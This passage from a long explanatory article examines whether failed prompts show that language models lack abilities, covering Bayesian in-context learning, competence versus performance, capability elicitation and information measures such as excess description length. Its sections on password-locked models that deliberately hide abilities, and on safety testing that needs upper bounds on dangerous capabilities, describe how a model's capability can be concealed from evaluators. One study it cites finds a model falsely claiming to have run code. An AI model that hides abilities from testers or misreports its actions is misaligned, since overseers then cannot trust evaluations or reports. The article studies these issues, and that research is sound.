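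### How Bayesian real models are

The coin argument describes an ideal predictor, and language models measurably depart from that ideal. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian predictor's forecast can't drift in a direction that is predictable from what it already knows. If it gives heads a probability of 0.5 now, and would move to 0.67 after a head and 0.33 after a tail, its next forecast still averages 0.5. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

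Later work suggests that the models are roughly Bayesian but flawed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that several open models gave to heads and tails. All of them favoured heads before seeing any flips. When a prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning mostly ignored the figure and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully accurate. The updates looked Bayesian except that the models gave older flips less weight.

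*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) ran a similar test on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, using the same (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula as the standard. The smaller models changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often moved theirs closer to 0 or 1 than the flips justified. Part of the deviation could come from the formula, which assumes a flat prior, since a model that has read mostly about fair coins has no reason to start with one. But the prior should matter less as the flips accumulate, so it probably doesn't explain overconfidence late in a sequence.

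These models come from 2024 or earlier, and coin flips are a narrow test. Still, the results weaken the inference that a model lacks a task if it fails after a long, informative prompt. That inference holds for an ideal predictor, but a real model may have the task in its mixture and give the prompt too little weight.

### Describing a task and reasoning about it

An English prompt can also express "one of two coins", which the sequences of flips in the coin experiments can't. Genewein and colleagues describe a formal counterpart, in which the pretraining mixture includes sources that treat the start of a text as a program and then follow it. A text prompt can then produce any mixture of coins that a program can specify. The researchers call this construction artificial, but suggest that a mixture of programs may describe frontier models better than a mixture of simple tasks.

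If a model can follow descriptions, it may be able to do a new task by combining familiar parts. Xie and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021 but did not test it. GPT-NeoX did something similar when it tagged words with arbitrary numbers instead of familiar labels. The second negative case, a substantially new task, is therefore hard to apply to language models. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say what counts as new at this scale. A model may also fail to act on a description it has read, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

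The single-layer proof and the memorisation proof also leave out written reasoning, because both cover only one pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs once for every token and can use its earlier results, so it can do calculations that don't fit into one pass. For instance, it could count characters one at a time.

However, extra computation does not supply missing information, such as a dataset's labelling conventions. The counting argument for text still holds when the model reasons before it answers, because 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts lead to at most 10⁵⁰⁰ different lists of final answers. Tools can add information, since their output becomes part of the text the model reads. This may be one reason coding agents with an interpreter did well in Brainfuck, where demonstrations had barely helped.

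## Models with an ability that is known to be hidden

A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if nobody knows whether the model could do the task. Researchers have therefore deliberately hidden abilities in models and tested which methods recover them. How far the results apply to AMR graphs or FORM programs depends partly on an older dispute about whether a model can have an ability it doesn't show.

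### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. The distinction is usually credited to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. A tired native speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is missing", but the slip doesn't show that she never learned subject-verb agreement.

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, denies that language models have such a gap. Part of his evidence comes from asking ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed. He writes of the models that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, discuss his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

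1. A model's weights and the text it has read so far fully determine its probabilities for the next token.
2. The model computes these probabilities every time, so nothing like tiredness can interfere.
3. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model.
4. A wrong answer therefore shows a lack of competence.

The first two steps hold for any single input, but they don't establish how the model would respond to a different prompt for the same task. For example, adding a few demonstrations to the prompt greatly improved GPT-5.2's dependency trees.

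The third step is weaker now, since many newer models do better when they write out more reasoning. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives a clearer counterexample. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal computation before it produces a word. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, where someone needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and text, the model favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

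Katzir could reply that most models do a fixed amount of computation per token, and that a model writing out its reasoning processes a new text at every step. But then competence would be a property of a model and a text together, and failure on one prompt would be weak evidence about how the model does on others.

### Reading the probabilities instead of asking

Hu and Levy tested whether prompts miss knowledge that a model's probabilities reveal. They used three Flan-T5 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They compared directly measuring the probability a model gave to a word or sentence with asking the model about the same material in three different wordings.

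| Task | Items | Direct method | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 606 texts | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word is likely to come next? |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of the two is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good English sentence? |
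| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | As above | Which of the two is better? |

The direct method nearly always did best. A few cases went the other way, including the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words better when instructed to. The two methods also agreed less on individual items as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt of this kind does not prove that a model lacks a piece of grammar.

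The comparison in the third row is uneven because the direct method always compares two sentences, while the prompt is a yes-or-no question about one. When the prompt also included both sentences, every model that had been above chance became more accurate, but the direct method was still generally more accurate. Hu and Levy did not test prompts with demonstrations. They also left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide their probabilities.

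It is also debatable whether the probabilities of bare sentences should be called "competence", since the answer to a prompt is just as much a product of the same network's probabilities. Hu and Levy say only that the natural place to draw a line, if anyone wants one, would be between these probabilities and the answers to prompts.

Reading a model's probabilities for structured outputs removes format errors but not other obstacles. When GPT-NeoX labelled parts of speech this way, it could not produce an invalid tag, but without demonstrations it still got most tags wrong.

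### Demands that a test adds

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always treating a failed test as proof that the competence is missing. They distinguish three kinds of factor that can spoil a test:

- **Task demands:** the test also requires something unrelated to the ability in question, such as passing explicit judgement on a sentence.
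- **Limits on computation:** the model has too few steps to work out the answer, as Huginn did.
- **Interference:** a competing process inside the network disturbs the one that would solve the task. Small transformers trained to add numbers on a clock-like scale can develop a general method, yet keep failing on new sums until they lose the answers they had memorised earlier.

Test conditions can also differ between the systems compared. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had no task-specific context. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

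Some cases are more disputed. Models can complete letter patterns such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?", but do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Critics took the drop as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. Unless researchers test such explanations separately, they can use them to excuse almost any failure.

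*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, tests for hidden ability by dividing a task into steps and scoring each step under three conditions. "Natural" capability is the score when the model does the earlier steps itself, "intrinsic" capability is the score when the tester supplies correct results for those steps, and "resilience" is the score when the tester supplies wrong ones.

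If a model names 50% of relations correctly when it must also find the entities, and 80% when someone marks them, much of its difficulty is in finding entities. Christou and Tsoumakas supplied the entities in every prompt, so GPT-5.4's deficit in their study must come from something else. However, this method covers only the steps that the tester thought to list, and it is easy to overlook knowledge of a dataset's labels.

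### What it takes to have an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on hidden abilities. In the paper's terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from someone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

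This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may always exist. It also leaves some cases unclear. The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote some FORM programs that ran, but only with a short guide in the prompt. The guide gave it the syntax, but the model still had to compose the program. Whether it had the ability to write FORM depends on which contribution seems larger.

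*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score over many similar questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that succeeds with one prompt in a hundred would have the capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, but here the capability would probably count as latent.

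Neither definition fully handles answers that are right by accident. If a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct but isn't evidence that the model can add. Philosophers have borrowed a remedy from the analysis of human abilities, where the test is often whether a person would succeed if they tried. In their version for models, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

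A tester can check whether an output is directed at the task by changing the input, without assuming the model has an inner intention. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The tester then discards outputs that fail the check and counts successes among the rest. This would exclude SmolLM3-3B's zeros in relation extraction, since a model that prints the same marker for every sentence isn't naming relations. An answer of `inception` on TACRED is harder to classify, because it is directed at naming the relation, though perhaps not in TACRED's terms. Whether it passes depends on how the tester defined the task.

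### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by building models for which they knew the right verdict in advance. For each task they used a strong source of answers, usually a good model trained further on the task, and a much weaker model. They trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it made real attempts but mostly failed. They then trained a third model, built from the same pretrained network as the strong one, to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and weak answers otherwise.

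The resulting password-locked model has the strong model's ability, as anyone with the password can confirm. The researchers then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password, and measured how close the model came to its score with the password, which is the ceiling. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is called elicitation.

The main experiments tested open models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks. The demonstrations did not come from the strong model, since a real tester would not have its answers.

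| Task | Problems | Demonstrations | Needed for most of the recovery | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4's solutions | A handful, often one | Close to the ceiling |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions | A handful, often one | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Reference explanations | A handful | Well below the ceiling |
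| MMLU multiple choice | 15,439 | Correct answers | A few hundred | Close to the ceiling |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Training repeated each small set many times. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are short. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A worked solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model can't learn to reproduce it by memorising one letter.

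Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also restored the model's ability in the others, even when each branch had its own password. When a model had locked abilities in both code and mathematics, demonstrations from one helped recover the other. Recovery on MMLU varied more by subject.

A variation on the design is closer to the problem of unfamiliar formats. The researchers replaced the password with a change of language and notation, training a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with ordinary notation and badly in Spanish with a plain-text notation. Training on a few correct Spanish examples restored good answers in Spanish, even though the model had seen no correct Spanish solutions while its ability was being locked. The model still had the mathematical ability, and the training had to connect it to a different way of writing. If a model's knowledge of sentence structure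 were similarly disconnected from AMR's notation, a few correct graphs should help a great deal.

### Where recovery fell short

Poor demonstrations limited performance regardless of their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceiling. In bug explanation, training on the strong model's own answers brought the locked model close to its ceiling, but training on the reference answers left it far below. The shortfall came from the reference answers, which the locked model probably couldn't imitate well.

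Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. In each of the 50 rounds of their simplest version, the model wrote 640 answers, a program kept the best 64, and the researchers trained the model on those. This recovered most of the ability in code and bug explanation. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave few correct answers to reward. Models locked to produce random tokens did not recover at all.

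In a control experiment, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, which was surprising because those answers contained nothing worth copying. Any fine-tuning may restore a little of the hidden ability. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but small gains from a few examples should be interpreted with caution.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of clever prompting, since they made no special effort to make the lock resist it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with other methods, including fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. They used password-locked models and a second type of model whose ability was harder to recover.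 On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both types of model, while steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant type. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

The tasks may differ because a prompt has to do less to draw out a short answer. A multiple-choice question takes one correct token, whereas a working program takes hundreds in a row. Graphs, trees and long entity lists also take many correct tokens, so a failed prompt on those tasks is probably weaker evidence of a missing ability than a failed prompt on a multiple-choice test.

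### Fine-tuned scores depend on the format

Even after fine-tuning, a model's score can understate what it can do, because the layout of the training examples affects the score. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played chess from two kinds of prompt. One gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation, and the other split the same moves into alternating chat messages. Before fine-tuning, among the prompts that reliably produced something in the form of a move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

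Fine-tuning on good moves largely removed the differences caused by the wording of the instructions, but models trained on the split-message layout still made more illegal moves than those trained on the other layout. No fine-tuned version matched a related model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time when it continued a tournament record.

The experiment covered only one game and one model, and GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a great many games in tournament notation. Critics also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changed the weights too little, and that more examples might have closed the gap. The result shows that a score obtained after training in one format may not be the best the model can reach, but given these limitations, it doesn't show that fine-tuning in general fails to bring out an ability.

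The choice of labels can have a similar effect that an ordinary test set would miss. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini learned to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative from a prompt that asked only for an "evaluation". The labels were the words themselves, 1 and 0, the same numbers reversed, or the arbitrary pair "Horizontal" and "Vertical". Models trained with each set of labels could also classify tweets in French, but only those trained with the words or the normal numbers ever learned to follow a new instruction to give the opposite answer. A model may learn an arbitrary label from examples without connecting it well to its other abilities.

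### When a score is meant to set an upper limit

Much of the interest in elicitation comes from safety testing. Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A high score shows that the model can do the test tasks, but a low score is reassuring only if nobody could later get much better performance from the model. The developer therefore needs an upper limit on the model's ability, and a test result alone gives only a lower limit.

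Fine-tuning can support a claim about the upper limit of a model's ability if three conditions hold. The training tasks must be similar enough to the test tasks that the same obstacle limits the model on both. The demonstrations or grades must reward the best work the model can do. The training must remove the obstacle with the number of examples available.

The results with Llama-7B's answers suggest that the second condition is the most doubtful for very capable models. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results weaken the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which measured some dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. People can also demonstrate a method that suits them better than it suits the model. For example, a training set of handwritten Brainfuck programs would have taught the method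 that the strongest coding agents gave up in favour of generators.

Any limit also applies only under particular conditions of use. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their models to test whether fine-tuning finds what some prompt could have found, and they say the results may not indicate what a model could do with tools or much more training. The Brainfuck results showed that tools can make a large difference.

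### Abilities that nobody hid

A password is a much simpler obstacle than most natural ones. The locked model has learned a rule with two branches, and fine-tuning only has to make it take the other branch. In a natural failure, the obstacle may depend on the context in complicated ways. The strong behaviour is also unusually prominent in most of these models because the researchers had just trained it in. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that ordinary failures could take many more examples to fix.

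They tested part of this worry with small transformers (18 million weights) that apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, though still only a small number. An ability that was never freely available therefore seems harder to recover, at least in this artificial task.

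Hidden abilities can occur naturally in partly trained models. Developers often test copies of a model saved during pretraining, and these copies may know an answer before they can reliably pick it from a multiple-choice list. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn (2025) proposes training each copy on a separate set of multiple-choice questions before the real test. Scores improved on all but one of the test datasets. The training questions could also have taught the models some facts, but more likely they taught the format, which let the models use what they already knew.

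A password-locked model has already learned everything a correct answer requires, but a model that has never seen a dataset's rules for `value-others` or `comp:poss` has no hidden knowledge of them to recover, even if it can interpret every sentence. A few examples can then help both by drawing out grammar the model has already learned and by supplying conventions it hasn't, and a higher score doesn't show how much each contributed.

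How quickly a model learns gives a rough hint of whether it already had an ability. The locked models recovered most of their ability to write code from a handful of examples, whereas the smallest set of FORM examples that Chargeishvili tried had 1,158. That would fit the view that Qwen3-8B had a lot of FORM to learn, but nobody tested it after four examples or 40. The MMLU results also show that needing hundreds of examples doesn't prove an ability was missing. Short answers carry so little information that the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model learned. Some researchers therefore measure the information in the training data instead, using a quantity called excess description length.

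## Measuring whether fine-tuning elicits or teaches

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a task from 0% to 80% either by eliciting an ability the model already had or by teaching it predictive knowledge it lacked, and the scores alone do not distinguish the two. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how much information fine-tuning has to add, assuming that eliciting an ability takes far less information than teaching one.

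### Counting trained parameters

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and others fine-tuned models while letting only a few randomly chosen parameters change (parameters are a model's weights, plus any numbers that a method such as LoRA adds). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, those results would be scores of up to 50% and of 77%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across model sizes, model families and types of task.

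A low count of trained parameters suggests elicitation because a few parameters can store only a little information. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to describe most skills from scratch, so the frozen parameters must already have contained most of what the task required. The counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of which parameters to train might need fewer.

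A high count is harder to interpret because it depends on how the model is trained. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only a handful of numbers, which scale fixed random patterns of change throughout the network. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and a program rewarded those with the right final answer.

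| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because a reward carries at most one bit per answer, all of it about success, while a worked solution contains a lot of wording that is irrelevant to correctness but that supervised training makes the model fit anyway. Counting parameters under supervised fine-tuning alone would therefore make this ability seem much less accessible than it is.

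Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. Qwen may have needed fewer because it saw similar problems in pretraining, which is what the measure should detect, but design differences between the two families could also explain the gap. All of these results come from mathematics.

Parameters aren't equally useful as storage either. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that LoRA adapters (the sets of added matrices) hold a couple of bits per trained parameter, and that the amount depends less on the number of parameters than on where they are in the network.

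One way around these problems is to compare counts instead of interpreting each one alone. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) did this for behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does. For instance, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B responds to certain unusual prompts by claiming to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour and updated only 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters, the behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached when they updated all of them. The figure was 0% for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model.

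The difference disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained too few parameters for the model to learn anything, and when they trained all of them, because the model then learned everything. The useful range also varied. To get Gemma 3 to express apparent distress, they had to train 15% to 25% of its parameters in one experiment but only 5% in another. They have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

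### Counting bits

The number of trained parameters limits how much information training could have stored, while excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information it did store. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) derives EDL from a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.87 takes about 0.2 bits. This number of bits is the loss that training is designed to reduce.

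Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a fine-tuned model without sending its billions of weights. Both have the same pretrained model, training procedure and questions, but only Alice has the answers.

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current prediction and sends it. A surprising answer costs many bits.
2. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice encodes the second answer using the updated model, and they continue in this way to the last one.

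Bob can then go over the same answers again as often as Alice did, at no further cost, and ends up with her model. The length of her message is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trained on it. Part of that message taught the model nothing lasting, because even the finished model can't predict every answer with certainty. To remove this part, Donoway and colleagues subtract what n new answers would cost under the final model:

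```
EDL = sum over n examples of (loss before training on the example)
      − n × (final loss on held-out examples)
```

Two invented training runs each use 100 examples. In both, the loss is 3 bits on the first example and 0.2 bits on the last. In the fast run, the loss is 3 bits on each of the first two examples and 0.2 bits on every later one. In the slow run, the loss falls steadily, so it averages 1.6 bits.

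| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's message | 2 × 3 + 98 × 0.2 = 25.6 bits | 100 × 1.6 = 160 bits |
| Cost under the final model | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits |
| EDL | 5.6 bits | 140 bits |

The runs would look the same if we compared only their losses before and after training. EDL distinguishes them because it also depends on how quickly the loss fell. The fast run looks like elicitation, since two examples were enough to show the model what to do, and the slow one looks like teaching.

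Donoway and colleagues rely less on a single value of EDL than on how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. If the fast run had 200 examples, its EDL would still be 5.6 bits, so EDL per example would halve from 0.056 to 0.028. They treat a curve that falls from the start as a sign of elicitation. When fine-tuning teaches, the curve can rise first, because early examples help little until the model has seen enough of the subject to generalise.

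They illustrate the rise with a task made up of separate concepts, each of which the model must see once to learn. With 50 equally common concepts, each saving 3 bits per example once learned, their formula gives an EDL per example of about 0.26 bits after 10 examples, 0.90 after 90 and 0.30 after 500. The value is low at first because most test questions concern concepts the model hasn't seen. Near the peak it has seen most of them, and after that new examples mostly repeat what it knows.

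### Random labels, rare rules and new formats

EDL can be zero however long training lasts. Suppose each answer is one of four labels chosen at random. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode in the first pass, and a new one still takes 2 bits under the final model, so with 100 examples EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. If the model memorised the training labels and became overconfident, and its final loss on new examples rose to 2.5 bits, EDL would be 200 − 250 = −50 bits. A negative value usually means that training went on too long or was badly tuned.

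EDL also gives little weight to rare cases. A rule that saves 3 bits on 2% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.06 bits. In a dataset with many rare labels, a model could learn a rare relation perfectly and substantially raise macro-F1, which weights all relations equally, while EDL barely changed.

A single example can be enough to elicit a latent ability when it rules out many interpretations of a task. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely and is then shown an answer that only one of them predicts. The model gave that answer a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits, and afterwards only one rule is left. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model of this kind to explain why very little data can be enough. If the example identifies which of the model's existing skills applies, it doesn't have to contain the skill itself.

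When a model learns a format, EDL per example falls early on, as it does in elicitation, even if the model still has to learn the subject. Models need only a few examples to learn to begin with "The answer is", so the loss on those words drops quickly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Teaching a skill in advance

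The companion paper *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the experiments behind the theory. They cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights and a smaller-scope model, TinyStories-1B. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best score.

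Two controls make this more convincing. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to near zero, as expected. For tasks that fine-tuning seemed to teach rather than elicit, they first trained the model on a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The target task then needed about 10 to 100 times less information, and the curve changed to the one associated with elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge and measured the effect. However, a newly taught skill may be easier to elicit than one a model picked up incidentally during pretraining.

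Donoway and colleagues also use EDL to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. When fine-tuning taught the task, LoRA fell behind once EDL exceeded roughly 1 bit per trained parameter. That is plausible if adapters store only a couple of bits per parameter, as Tan and colleagues found. When fine-tuning elicited an existing ability, LoRA fell behind at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. Donoway and colleagues leave open why an adapter should fall short when it has used so little of its capacity.

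### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and others reached the same question by studying instruction tuning. In 2023, they found that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to users' requests.

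Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as superficial. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from a change to its output layer, which turns the network's internal result into probabilities for the next token. They trained only that layer of the pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the corresponding chat models. This removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as the full training had. It recovered an average of 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but only 58% on school mathematics.

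Some errors remained with the new output layer. When asked for the total price of some pastries, the original model just added the prices per dozen. With the new layer, it worked through the calculation step by step and got each subtotal right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

### The shortest program that does the task

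Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace this definition with one based on information. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that can use the model's weights and reach a chosen score:

```
C(task at score s | model) = length of the shortest program that
                             uses the model and scores at least s
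```

The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The researchers wrote three types of Python program and did not count the model or standard libraries towards their length. The first type contained a compressed prompt, the second contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when it ran, and the third contained an already trained LoRA adapter. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

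Some of the programs were only hundreds of bytes long, whereas pretraining used terabytes of text. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Following precise instructions took longer programs, and every model reached its best score at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

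The programs themselves can't explain this performance. The same methods scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K when applied to Olmo3-7B with random weights, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

Reaching a model's best score could still take a large program. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' instruction tuning and other later training, the model scored higher, and making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the later training made existing abilities easier to reach. It may also have taught the model something about GSM8K, because the developers included the dataset's training problems in it.

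Their definition addresses the criticism that scores often keep rising as fine-tuning data grows. A task can need few bits to reach a score of 72% and many more to reach 80%, so the hypothesis has to be stated for a particular score. The definition also makes the output-layer test look arbitrary. Training only that layer required a long program and gave low accuracy compared with the other methods. A model can also have existing knowledge that changing the last layer isn't enough to reach.

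This measure is closely related to EDL. A program that contains compressed training examples is much like Alice's message, except that the program must also include the questions. EDL subtracts the part of the message that the final model still couldn't predict, while program length includes it.

### New information in small amounts

All of these measures give estimates of information that depend on the method used. A lower learning rate makes the loss fall more slowly, so Alice's message gets longer and EDL rises, even if the final model is just as good. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise comparing EDL only between runs that use the same training procedure. They have developed EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet be applied to the reinforcement learning that did so well with 13 parameters. In principle, program length doesn't depend on the method, because it refers to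 the best possible program, but in practice the estimate depends on which programs the researchers tried.

Parameter counts can overstate how much information fine-tuning added about a task more than any other measure does. Fine-tuning can't have added more information about the task than the training set contained, however many weights it changed. Storing one bit for each of SmolLM3's 3 billion weights takes 100 times as much space as the largest training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used.

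There is also no agreed point at which elicitation becomes teaching. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set one, and instead report the whole trade-off between length and score. The shape of the EDL curve is an alternative to a fixed cut-off, but a real task can mix both processes. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue in which "seizure" is HP:0001250. Some pairs were already latent, meaning that the model held information about the code but didn't reliably produce it when always choosing the most probable token. The model learned these pairs faster and more accurately than the others. The same training run elicited some facts and taught others, and a single total would combine the two.

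With codes like these, EDL also depends on how the researcher splits the data. Learning one term's code barely helps with another's, so if the test set contained only new terms, EDL would be near zero, as with random labels, even though the model had learned many facts. If the same terms could appear in both the training and test sets, EDL would count those facts.

For structured tasks, the most important limitation of EDL is that a small amount of information can still be entirely new. Suppose a model can already tell apart the 37 main relations of Universal Dependencies and lacks only their names. There are 37! (about 10⁴³) ways to pair 37 names with 37 relations, so learning the right one takes log₂(37!), or about 143 bits. Grammatical knowledge can't supply those bits, so this is teaching in the strict sense, but it would look like elicitation by any measure of quantity. EDL can therefore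 show that a model had little left to learn, but it can't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model something new.

### Running EDL on a treebank

The tasks named in these papers don't include parsing or extraction. Translation and multi-step reasoning have long outputs, but those outputs don't have to use a fixed set of labels or form a valid tree. Published learning curves can't be used to calculate EDL for parsing or extraction, because EDL needs the loss on each example before the model trained on it, and a curve such as the one for FORM records how many programs ran.

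Dependency parsing would be a good place to start, because every word has exactly one correct head and one correct relation. FORM programs would be harder, since two correct programs can differ in every variable name. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose an open model and fix the optimiser, learning rate and adapter size for every run.
2. Teach the model the layout first, using tables with one row per word and meaningless entries in place of heads and relations.
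3. Go through n sentences once. Before each update, record how many bits the correct heads and relations cost, and ignore all other tokens.
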